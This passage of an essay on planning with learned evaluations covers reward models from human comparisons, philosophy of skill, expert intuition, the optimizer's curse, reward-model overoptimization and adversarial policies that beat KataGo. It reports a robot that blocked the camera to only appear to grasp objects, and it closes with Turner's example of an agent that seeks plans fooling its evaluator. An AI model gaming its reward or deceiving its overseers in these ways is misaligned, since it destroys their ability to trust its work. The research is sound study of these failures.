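A planner with no stated criterion would need a learned score for finished plans as well as a learned value for unfinished ones. This is feasible for text. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a value model to estimate the final reward of unfinished text, and engineers often discard that model after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) kept it, used it to guide a tree search like AlphaZero's, and found that this outperformed the trained policy alone. If the reward comes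 from a model of people's comparisons, no formula determines which finished text is best or which opening is more promising, but the search still works because it only needs numerical scores.

The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their raters support a more modest claim than Google DeepMind's (2017), which was that learning from comparisons removes the need for a person to specify a goal in advance. Hired contractors comparing clips of Hopper doing its ordinary task were told to look first for the robot's centre moving to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, to choose the one with the higher centre. A programmer could have written this explicit objective in code. For the Atari game BeamRider, raters were told that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad.

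Such instructions can change the outcome a lot. For a robot called Ant, contractors had to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The agent trained on their choices clearly outperformed one trained on choices a program made using the task's own reward formula, even though that formula already included a bonus for staying upright.

The backflip comes closer to an unstated objective. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, with only "a backflip" as the goal. Like "a good evening", this goal rules some things out, such as lying still, but it doesn't determine which of two clumsy half-turns is better. The researchers had to judge that, and the network learned from their judgements. By Cummins's test, the goal of a backflip was explicit to the researchers, who could reason from it and change it. The network only executed what it had learned, and probably nobody could have stated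 the finer preferences it picked up.

Raters also must be able to see what matters. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

### Rubrics and trained scorers

A rubric is a written list of things that a good answer should contain or do, and it falls between a test with one right answer and a bare preference. *KARL* uses a form of rubric to grade reports on biomedical questions. It breaks each reference answer into short facts called nuggets, about seven per question on average, and grades a report by how well it covers them. If a report omits a nugget, anyone can see which one and dispute whether it belonged on the list, whereas a reward model would only give the report a lower score. But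 a report could cover every nugget and still be badly organized, and the rubric wouldn't penalize this unless someone had listed organization as a criterion.

Besides counting solved tasks, Bhandari and colleagues had a language model check the agents' work against a list of 28 bad habits. On 36 hard tasks, K2-Horizon got stuck repeating itself in 24 percent of ordinary attempts, and the selectors reduced this by 14 to 16 percentage points. Even the failed attempts improved, from an average of 3.9 bad habits to 2.7, which a single score for the finished task would not have shown.

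Which works better, a written criterion or a trained scorer, seems to depend on the task. The selectors in Bhandari and colleagues' study improved the results without special training. They had only a written instruction to pick the command most likely to make genuine progress and to avoid repeating what had already failed. But the paper also notes that untrained judges have not always been good enough at choosing a robot's actions. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) trains a judge for that purpose. The judge writes out its reasoning about a proposed action and ends with yes or no. The program averages several such verdicts, so an action with three yeses out of four scores 0.75.

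*KARL* compared its trained value model with a more general method, in which the agent reads the answers from several runs and writes a final one. The general method helped on all six kinds of task, including ones where voting is impossible because no two answers are alike. The value model did better on BrowseComp-Plus, the task that supplied its training data.

*DecoupleSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. A language model first rated each step of a search from −1 to 1. The program then corrected these ratings according to whether the final answer was right, and trained two value models on the corrected ratings, one for plans and one for search results. With a smaller language model, the share of exactly correct answers was 39.9 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for a version that considered only one option at a time. With a larger model, the shares were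 44.6 and 40.4 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the ratings, but the correction is sensible because a language model that hasn't been trained as a judge may misrate an unfinished search.

### Values written as sentences

The value of an unfinished plan can be put into words, just as a rubric puts the criterion for a finished product into words. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that an ordinary numerical value gives an agent the "what" but not the "why". For example, a chess position might be worth 0.4 because of an immediate threat or a lasting advantage, and the number doesn't show which. They replace the number with a written assessment, which might mention that a pawn is about to break through on the left.

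The agent can learn to write such assessments by a method that parallels ordinary reinforcement learning. It plays a few moves ahead from a given position several times and writes an assessment of each position it reaches. A large language model combines these into one assessment of the starting position, the verbal equivalent of averaging numbers. A smaller model then trains on the combined assessment. To choose a move, a language model reads the assessments of the candidates and reasons about which is best.

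Feng and colleagues tested this on five-by-five Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a pawn to the other side. After training, the small model identified the side with the advantage more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the best model that was only prompted and 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also tried untrained written assessments in two simple mazes. The assessments helped the agent in one maze and hurt it in the other, where the results varied a lot. The agent did best in both mazes when it combined assessments from several steps ahead. To be reliable, a written evaluation had to draw on what happened later in the game.

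A written assessment meets more of Cummins's conditions than a number does, because the agent can use "a pawn is about to break through" as a premise and check it against the board. But the Breakthrough test measured only whether the model named the right side, and a model could do that well while giving the wrong reasons.

### Scores that hide disagreement

So far we have treated people's preferences as shared. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, no matter who is judging, which can hide a lot of disagreement.

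Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a detailed one, and 60 prefer the short one. The reward model will learn to score short answers higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and pick the short answer six times out of ten, in which case it hardly matters which answer a planner chooses. But if 60 people firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want detailed ones, a planner that always takes the highest score will disappoint the same 40 people every time. The model learns the same gap in both cases, and the comparisons are identical unless somebody has recorded who made each choice.

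With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one.

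Disagreement between contractors may already have affected the 2017 experiments. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of comparisons generated from the game's real reward. Often they worked only as well as a generated set 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors, mistakes, and the contractors' uneven pace as possible reasons, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

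Engineers can avoid the problem by training a separate reward model for each person, as the designer of the ratings planner did by training it on one driver's trips. That becomes a lot of work if each person has to make 900 comparisons. A written objective makes the disagreement easier to notice, though it doesn't settle it either. If the instruction is "prefer short answers", the 40 people who want detail can read it and object, which would be much harder if all they had was a gap of 0.4 between two scores.

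## Skilled action guided by evaluations people cannot state

The researchers who taught Hopper its backflip could pick the better of two clumsy attempts, though they probably couldn't have explained every choice. Skilled people judge their own actions similarly, and often much faster. A mountain biker who enters a bend a little too fast feels that something is wrong and shifts her weight before she could describe the problem. Philosophers disagree about where the standard behind that feeling comes from.

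### The mountain biker

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Peter Railton begin from the same account of skill, proposed by psychologists who studied competitive mountain biking. On this account, a rider has a control model, a mental representation of how the things she controls affect the ride. It links her pressure on the pedals and the position of her weight to her speed and path round a corner, given the slope and surface. She can use it to predict what an adjustment will do and improve it when a prediction is wrong.

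In *The Skilful Origins of Human Normative Cognition*, Birch (2021) adds feelings to this model. Some mismatches between what the model predicts and what happens make the performance feel wrong. For example, a toolmaker who strikes a flint and hears a slightly different sound from the one she expected feels discontented with that strike. Training tunes these feelings until even a tiny error makes an expert uncomfortable. In Birch's view, the expert has then internalized a standard of correct performance that is implicit in the control model.

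The expert may be unable to put this standard into words. Birch predicts that people who struggle to give reasons for their adjustments to technique will also struggle to give reasons for their moral verdicts, but he offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results.

Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, objects that a model of causes and effects doesn't favour any action. If a rider brakes and slows down less than the model predicted, the model was wrong, whereas falling short of a standard means that her riding was wrong. Railton imagines a champion rider whose critics call her too careful to be exciting. She decides to take the wildest ride she can while staying in one piece. She enters a bend too fast, skids, regains control at the last instant and is delighted. She would have been annoyed with herself if she had gone round smoothly.

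We can put invented numbers on this:

| Speed into the bend | What the model predicts | Score if she wants a smooth ride | Score if she wants a wild ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | She rounds it cleanly | 10 | 2 |
| 28 km/h | She skids and recovers | 3 | 10 |
| 35 km/h | She falls | −50 | −50 |

The predictions are the same for both rides but the scores differ, so she should enter the bend at 20 km/h if she wants a smooth ride and at 28 km/h if she wants a wild one. Railton concludes that a system that controls movement needs a causal model and also something like a target, a reward function or a cost function (which gives lower numbers to better results).

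He also argues that a standard that only sorts actions into correct and incorrect would be a poor guide. Suppose a learner is copying a stone hand axe. Every stone is different, so she can never match the sample exactly. Under a pass-or-fail standard, all her attempts would fail, and she would not learn where to strike next. She needs a value function that rises as her stone gets closer to the sample and falls as she uses time and material. The robots that planned with a value network got stuck for a similar reason when every available movement scored close to zero.

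A lucky strike is also a problem for Birch. If it brings the stone closer to the sample than the learner predicted, the result doesn't match her prediction, but she should want to repeat the strike. Birch can reply that only some mismatches feel wrong, but that reply requires something beyond the causal model to separate the good surprises from the bad ones.

In *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, Birch (2021) responds to Railton by proposing a way to test their disagreement. Suppose a skilled rider rides clumsily on purpose to avoid embarrassing a less skilled companion. If her control model contains a standard of good riding, each clumsy movement should still feel wrong, and she will have to resist the urge to correct it. If the standard comes from her goal, clumsy riding should feel fine as long as it serves that goal. Birch suggests using interviews and questionnaires to find out which is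 true. He accepts that Railton's version "could well be right", but wants to keep his own as an option until there is better evidence.

If riders in this test reported that deliberate clumsiness felt fine, that would count against Birch, but both accounts could explain reports that it felt wrong. Railton holds that people usually act on several goals or values at once, and a rider who wants to spare her friend's feelings presumably still likes riding well. Her clumsy turns might feel wrong because they frustrate one of her other goals.

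The important point for planning is that both philosophers think skilled control needs some evaluation, and neither thinks the skilled person has to be able to state it. The rider can say that she wants a wild ride, but she probably can't say how much extra risk of falling a longer skid is worth, even though she has to make that trade-off at every bend. In other cases people don't even state the general goal. Railton describes taking a step back when someone stands too close during a conversation, without noticing the step or being able to state the rule about distance.

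### Does knowledge of facts guide skill?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts often act without any goal in mind. According to Fridland and Pavese's *Introduction to the Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Skill and Expertise*, he developed this view in opposition to John Searle, who held that an action is intentional only if the agent has a mental state that represents its goal. Dreyfus replied that anyone who examines skilled activity with an open mind will find people acting purposefully without such a representation. He thought this was true even of a grandmaster playing blitz chess, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

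Intellectualists such as Jason Stanley, Timothy Williamson and Carlotta Pavese hold that knowledge of facts guides every skilled action. In their view, someone who learns to swim learns some facts about swimming. Robertson and Hutto (2023) explain in *Against intellectualism about skill* that intellectualists allow this knowledge to work automatically, without reflection, and accept that an expert may be able to express it only by pointing or demonstrating. A woodcutter who knows exactly how to saw a log might only be able to tell a visitor, "I cut it like this." Because the knowledge can work automatically, the woodcutter doesn't have to consider a fact before acting on it, and intellectualists use this point to avoid Ryle's regress.

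Robertson and Hutto reject intellectualism. A visitor who watches the woodcutter could learn that *this* is a way to saw a log and still saw badly. Intellectualists therefore say that the woodcutter knows this fact in a special, practical way, much as a person can know a lot about Peter Parker without knowing that he is Spider-Man. Robertson and Hutto argue that intellectualists rely on this practical way of knowing to explain most of the woodcutter's skill, and that nobody has satisfactorily explained it.

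They also mention a study in which expert golfers described in detail how to putt but gave poor descriptions of putts they had just made. An expert's general statement may therefore not describe what guides a particular stroke. Stanley replies to cases like this that an expert can have a mistaken conscious belief about their method while an accurate unconscious belief guides the action. That may be true, but the golfer can't state an unconscious belief or argue with it.

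Much of this dispute concerns how people carry out actions they have already chosen, which has little to do with planning. A swimmer may move fluently without comparing any alternatives. The knowledge involved is also mostly about methods. Even if the woodcutter could describe his cut perfectly, the description wouldn't help him decide whether to saw the log today or leave it to dry until spring.

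Blitz chess bears on planning because the player has to choose among moves that lead to different positions. Robertson and Hutto note that the philosopher Barbara Montero argues, against Dreyfus, that grandmasters deliberate during blitz games. If Dreyfus is right, a grandmaster playing blitz is like AlphaZero's policy player, which picks strong moves without search, but if Montero is right, the grandmaster is planning very quickly. Neither view implies that the grandmaster can state what makes one position better than another.

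There is a similar disagreement about sport. Birch describes David Papineau's view that athletes consciously choose a broad strategy, such as aggressive or defensive batting, and then carry it out automatically. Wayne Christensen and colleagues, whose work on mountain bikers inspired the control model, think that conscious control also matters in the moment, such as when a rider adjusts to avoid an obstacle. Sterelny (2021), in *The Skill Hypothesis*, suggests that feelings about performance guide skill mainly while people are developing it, rather than from one moment to the next. A rider dissatisfied with a descent might then approach the next one differently. This is closer to planning than a mid-bend correction is, and the dissatisfaction can still be hard to put into words.

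### Fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders had an average of 23 years' experience, and the interviews covered 156 decision points. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of these decisions. In more than 80 percent, the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually went with it.

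*Sources of Power* (Klein, 1998) describes a firefighting lieutenant who could not explain such a judgement. He led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, so they withdrew to the living room. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant thought he must have extrasensory perception. Klein questioned him about the details and found that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, and also too quiet, because the floor was muffling the noise of the fire below.

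The lieutenant's feeling was a very good learned evaluation, but he doesn't seem to have planned, because he didn't predict the collapse or compare ways of fighting the fire. By the definition used here, most of the decisions in Klein's interviews weren't planning either, because the commanders went straight from recognizing the situation to acting.

Some commanders did imagine an action before taking it, especially when the situation was unusual. In another of Klein's cases, a rescue team had to lift a barely conscious woman off the metal supports of a highway sign. The officer in charge imagined lifting her with a rescue harness and saw that it would strain her back too much. He rejected another kind of strap for the same reason. Then he imagined using a ladder belt, found no problem, and gave the order. The officer was planning in a limited sense. Like the diner near the theatre, he stopped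 at the first option that seemed good enough.

The ladder belt was designed for firefighters and was too loose for the woman, who slipped through it as the team lifted her. Other firefighters on a ladder truck below caught her. The officer had made a bad prediction, but there was nothing wrong with his evaluation, since he would surely have rejected the belt if he had foreseen the fall. Stating his values would not have corrected the prediction.

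Klein's evidence has some weaknesses. The commanders described incidents from memory, and they may not have remembered options they considered for only half a second. Dramatic stories are also a biased sample, because an officer who feels uneasy and orders everyone out is less likely to tell the story if the floor holds.

### Evaluation and look-ahead in a simple game

Games allow stricter tests, because researchers can compare each move a person makes with a model's prediction. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, the same game in which agents trained by AlphaZero's method failed many puzzles. The paper's model of a human player combines an evaluation with a search.

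The evaluation is a weighted sum, like Stockfish's old formula. It counts useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and subtracts the opponent's total. Pieces near the centre also add to the score. The researchers estimated each player's weights from that player's moves.

The search explores the most promising line first. Suppose a player has two moves, which the evaluation scores at 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the 2.3 move and finds three replies, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to the player. The opponent should choose the reply worth 0.3, so the move's value drops to 0.3 and the search switches to the other move. The model discards moves with low initial scores. It also omits patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention.

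When 40 people played one another, the model predicted 41 percent of their moves, far more than random guessing would. In another experiment, the researchers estimated each person's weights from ordinary games and then asked the person to choose between two moves in new, deliberately difficult positions. The model predicted 59 percent of these choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the evaluation, the search and the lapses of attention to predict people's moves well.

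In a further experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents and gained an average of 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute about 36 of these points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' evaluations got slightly worse, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. The researchers measured the quality of these evaluations by how closely the players' scores for positions tracked the true values.

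In contrast, 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app improved their evaluations over their first 100 games, and also looked further ahead and overlooked less. They had more to learn, because their scores initially had a correlation of 0.48 with the true values, compared with 0.53 for the people in the laboratory. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that experts at chess and Go have better evaluations than beginners, because the important features of those games are much less obvious.

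More time to think didn't make people play better. With limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, people who had more time looked further ahead but also overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled the benefit. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* reports another kind of oversight, among people looking for winning moves in similar games. They could try out moves on a spare board, and they scored moves to decide which to explore. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible, which saved a lot of effort but made them miss their opponent's winning moves.

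Someone playing a game for the first time has had no chance to learn which positions are good. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people reason in this situation, using 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged how each game was likely to end, without playing it. The model that best matched their judgements simulated about six games and searched only one step ahead at each turn. It scored moves by how far they advanced the player's goal and how much they blocked the opponent's. It explained 81 percent of the variation in people's average judgements, while a model of expert play, with a deeper search and a more refined evaluation, explained only 65 percent.

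People can use a stated goal to build a rough evaluation before they have any experience to learn from. This advantage of explicit objectives is easy to overlook when looking at experts. But someone has to supply the goal, and the rules of a game specify one much better than most situations in life do.

It's less clear how much practised players could state about their evaluations, because the studies measured how people played and didn't test whether they could describe their criteria. Most could probably say that three in a row is better than two, but probably few could give the weights. The weights are part of the researchers' model of the players, much as the belief about the queen was an observer's description of a chess program. The model's list of patterns is also provisional. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* compares the model's predictions with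 a neural network's to find what the model is missing.

### What players know in the Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known evidence that people can choose well before they know why comes from a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player draws cards from four decks without knowing at the start how their payoffs differ. Every card from the two bad decks pays $100, but some also carry large penalties, so ten cards bring in $1,000 and lose $1,250. Cards from the two good decks pay only $50 each, but ten of them bring in $500 and lose $250.

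In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and colleagues gave the task to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. Electrodes measured how much the players sweated. The researchers asked the players what they knew and felt about the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten more.

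The healthy players soon began to sweat more just before they chose from a bad deck, and they began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. By about card 50 they had a hunch, and by about card 80 seven of the ten could explain how the decks differed. The other three never could, but they still chose well. The patients didn't develop the sweating response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

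Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the questions had been too vague. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), they asked players more specific questions, such as how they would rate each deck on a scale from −10 to 10 and what they expected to win or lose from it on average. Players who were choosing well nearly always knew enough about the decks to justify their choices. Players even favoured the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices.

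Detailed questions may have encouraged players to work out what they would otherwise have only felt. That objection is fair, but Bechara and colleagues still needed to show that players chose well without knowing why, and a player who gives a vague answer to a vague question may still know. The task is therefore weak evidence that unstated evaluations guide choices before people can state anything useful. Maia and McClelland didn't show that the players' knowledge caused their choices, either. Three patients understood the decks and still chose badly, which suggests that being able to state the right policy may not be enough to follow it, though the sample is very small.

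The task also tests planning less than it seems to. Each card has an immediate result, so a player can do well by learning each deck's average score and drawing from the deck with the highest, without imagining a sequence of actions.

In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) had ten patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people play four-in-a-row. The groups' median Elo ratings were −66, 34 and 28, respectively. The ventromedial patients overlooked more patterns than either of the other groups and looked less far ahead than the other patients. Their evaluations weren't significantly worse, but the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance, and with so few patients the study could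 easily have missed a real effect. Still, the results show that people can become worse at planning because they miss what is on the board, which a better statement of the goal wouldn't fix.

### When an unstated evaluation deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying its mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

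A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players never know which card is coming, but the odds are stable, so a good player can learn them. Fire commanders also work in a fairly regular environment, because heat, smoke and floors obey the same physics in every house. They often see the result of an order within minutes. Kahneman and Klein were much more doubtful about people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts, because those environments may contain very little that anyone could learn, even with many years of practice.

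Even in a regular environment, people may lack the feedback they need to learn. Kahneman and Klein contrast anaesthetists, who quickly see how a patient responds, with radiologists, who may get little information about whether their diagnoses were correct. AlphaZero met both conditions unusually well, because its games had fixed rules and every training game ended with a clear result.

Neither condition requires the expert to explain the judgement. Someone else can check whether the conditions hold and compare the expert's past judgements with what happened, without knowing what the expert was responding to. The expert's confidence is much less useful, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when they have had no chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals often have good intuitions about some parts of their work and bad ones about others, and may not notice when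 they move between them. A commander who has judged hundreds of house fires could feel equally certain at a burning chemical plant, where the usual signs may mean something different.

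## How planning exploits errors in a learned evaluation

A planner searches many possible plans and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. That plan may have the highest score because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it. The more plans the planner considers, the more likely it is that the evaluator will badly overrate at least one.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares two plans, each truly worth 10, and its evaluator independently scores each one either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of scores are 11 and 11, 11 and 9, 9 and 11, and 9 and 9. The planner picks the plan with the higher score, which is 11 in three of these cases and 9 in the fourth, so the chosen plan's score averages 10.5. That is half a point more than the plan is worth, even though the evaluator is unbiased, with an average score of exactly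 10 for each plan. With five such plans, the chosen plan scores 9 only when all five errors are negative, which happens one time in 32, so its average score rises to 10.94.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the winning score then exceeds the true worth of equally good plans. The figures for up to ten plans are Smith and Winkler's, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), and the last figure comes from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

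| Plans compared | Average exaggeration of the winning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of plans n, roughly like √(2 ln n) when n is large. For a million plans, it is a little under 5.

A short proof covers plans of unequal worth too. Let W be the plan with the winning score and B the plan that is really best. W's score is at least as high as B's, and W's worth is no higher than B's, so

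score(W) − worth(W) ≥ score(B) − worth(B)

The right side averages zero because the evaluator is unbiased and its errors don't affect which plan is actually best. The left side, the planner's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the plans become easier to tell apart. If the true values of three plans are spaced 1 apart, the planner picks the best plan 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of 3, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these results. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

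A plan can turn out worse than its score and still be the best choice available. In the example with two plans worth 10, the planner loses nothing by picking either. If all the scores are equally reliable, the plan with the highest score is usually still the best bet. The planner chooses badly when some scores are much less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by about 20 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

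### When the search leaves familiar cases

The errors discussed so far have been as likely to be negative as positive. A learned evaluator can make worse errors far from its training examples, where they may be large and may all have the same sign.

The ratings planner's network learned from one driver's ratings of past trips. Perhaps the trips the driver liked best had few traffic lights, and the network learned that fewer lights are better. That works well on ordinary roads. But a search through every possible route might find a farm track with no lights, and the network could score it above any road the driver has ever used. The driver had never rated a farm track, so nothing in training corrected the mistake. A random sample of the driver's usual routes would almost never include the track, but the search finds it because it looks for high scores.

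AlphaZero has some protection against this because it learns from games that its own search plays. If the search heads for a position that the network overrates, the program tends to lose from there, and training lowers the estimate. A reward model that stays fixed after training gets no such correction.

A written formula can go wrong in a similar way. The formula planner counts only minutes and tolls, not safety, so if it could also choose how fast to drive, it would speed through town. The arithmetic would be correct, but a search for high scores will give up any amount of what the formula omits for a slightly shorter trip. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which an agent that optimizes a fixed objective over a very large range of outcomes very probably does catastrophically badly. The proof depends on how much information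 the objective contains about what people want, so writing the objective down helps only if the writer includes more of that information.

### Overoptimized reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then searched for text that the smaller models scored highly. As the search intensified, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose only at first, then levelled off and fell.

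One way to search was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from what the language model would normally write, using a quantity called the KL divergence. It is 0 when nothing has changed, and it grows as the program comes to favour text that the language model would rarely have produced. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true score followed the formula

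R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how quickly the text improves at first and β sets how strongly the evaluator's errors drag it down later. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Responses compared | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after examining searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results of searches with 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the true score followed d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing.

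The optimizer's curse in its simplest form can't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise that varied as much as the true scores did. A response that scored 3 points above average would then have an expected true score 1.5 points above average. The score would overstate how good the response was, but higher-scoring responses would still be better on average, however far the search went. Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mostly because the search left the kind of text that the reward model had learned from. They give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the search will then produce answers that are much too long. They had seen this in other experiments.

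Later work has extended these results to newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge of true quality. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

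Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If people have made M comparisons, and the search may move the output by a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average true improvement can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much responses vary in quality, and p is the chance that any one response is a possible answer to the question. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. A planner can therefore do no better than find the best relevant response among those 2M. The best of n normally distributed values lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. The same expression gave the exaggeration in the optimizer's curse, but there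 the plans were all equally good and the differences between scores were pure error, whereas here the responses differ in quality.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. The best true score that each trained model could reach rose linearly with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a fit linear in M. A fit using ln M did almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form remains uncertain for that model. Returns from extra data therefore diminish fast. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M by only about 40 percent.

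Engineers can also use this result to decide how hard to search. The limit K should grow in line with ln(pM), which for best-of-n means the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Searching less leaves some of what the reward model learned from people unused, and searching more risks exploiting its errors. But Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a reward model in place of people, so neither group measured the further damage when people's own comparisons don't reflect what they want.

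### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Even a very good evaluator can have errors worth exploiting. Go is a fair test, because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plans much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to KataGo's estimates for any position. The opponent learned only from its own moves, and its training used less than 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

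The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into positions where a large ring of KataGo's stones is in danger and KataGo fails to protect it. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of the games even when it examined 10 million positions per move. In the earlier chess example, search corrected the score of an overrated capture once it reached the refuting reply. That works if the evaluator scores the danger correctly a move or two later. But if it misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, averaging over thousands of them won't remove the error.

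KataGo's developer began training it on positions of this kind, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The extra training stopped the original opponent from winning at all, but after further training of its own, the opponent won 92 percent of the time with a slight variation on its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender still lost 90 percent of its games to one new attacker, and 81 percent to another that had used less than 5 percent of the defender's computation. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. When the defenders searched very deeply, the best attackers' win rates fell to between 42 and 56 percent, which is still high for players that an amateur can beat.

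These results show that an evaluator can be very accurate on average and still contain large errors that a modest search will find. They are weaker evidence about planners on their own, because an opponent was searching for KataGo's mistakes, rather than KataGo itself. A planner that searches for the highest score from its own evaluator is in some ways in a worse position, since it both finds the errors and is misled by them.

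### Caring about work and caring about ratings

People evaluate plans with feelings that are surely full of errors, yet they rarely end up with anything like the farm track. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that this is because a person's values steer the search for plans and aren't quantities the search tries to maximize.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. The two boys might behave identically for years, but the one who cares about ratings has a reason to look for gaps in his mother's judgement. If he is clever enough, the highest-rated plan he can think of will probably be one that fools her. To get hard work out of him, she would need to judge correctly every plan he could come up with, and Turner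 thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build an evaluator that reliable.

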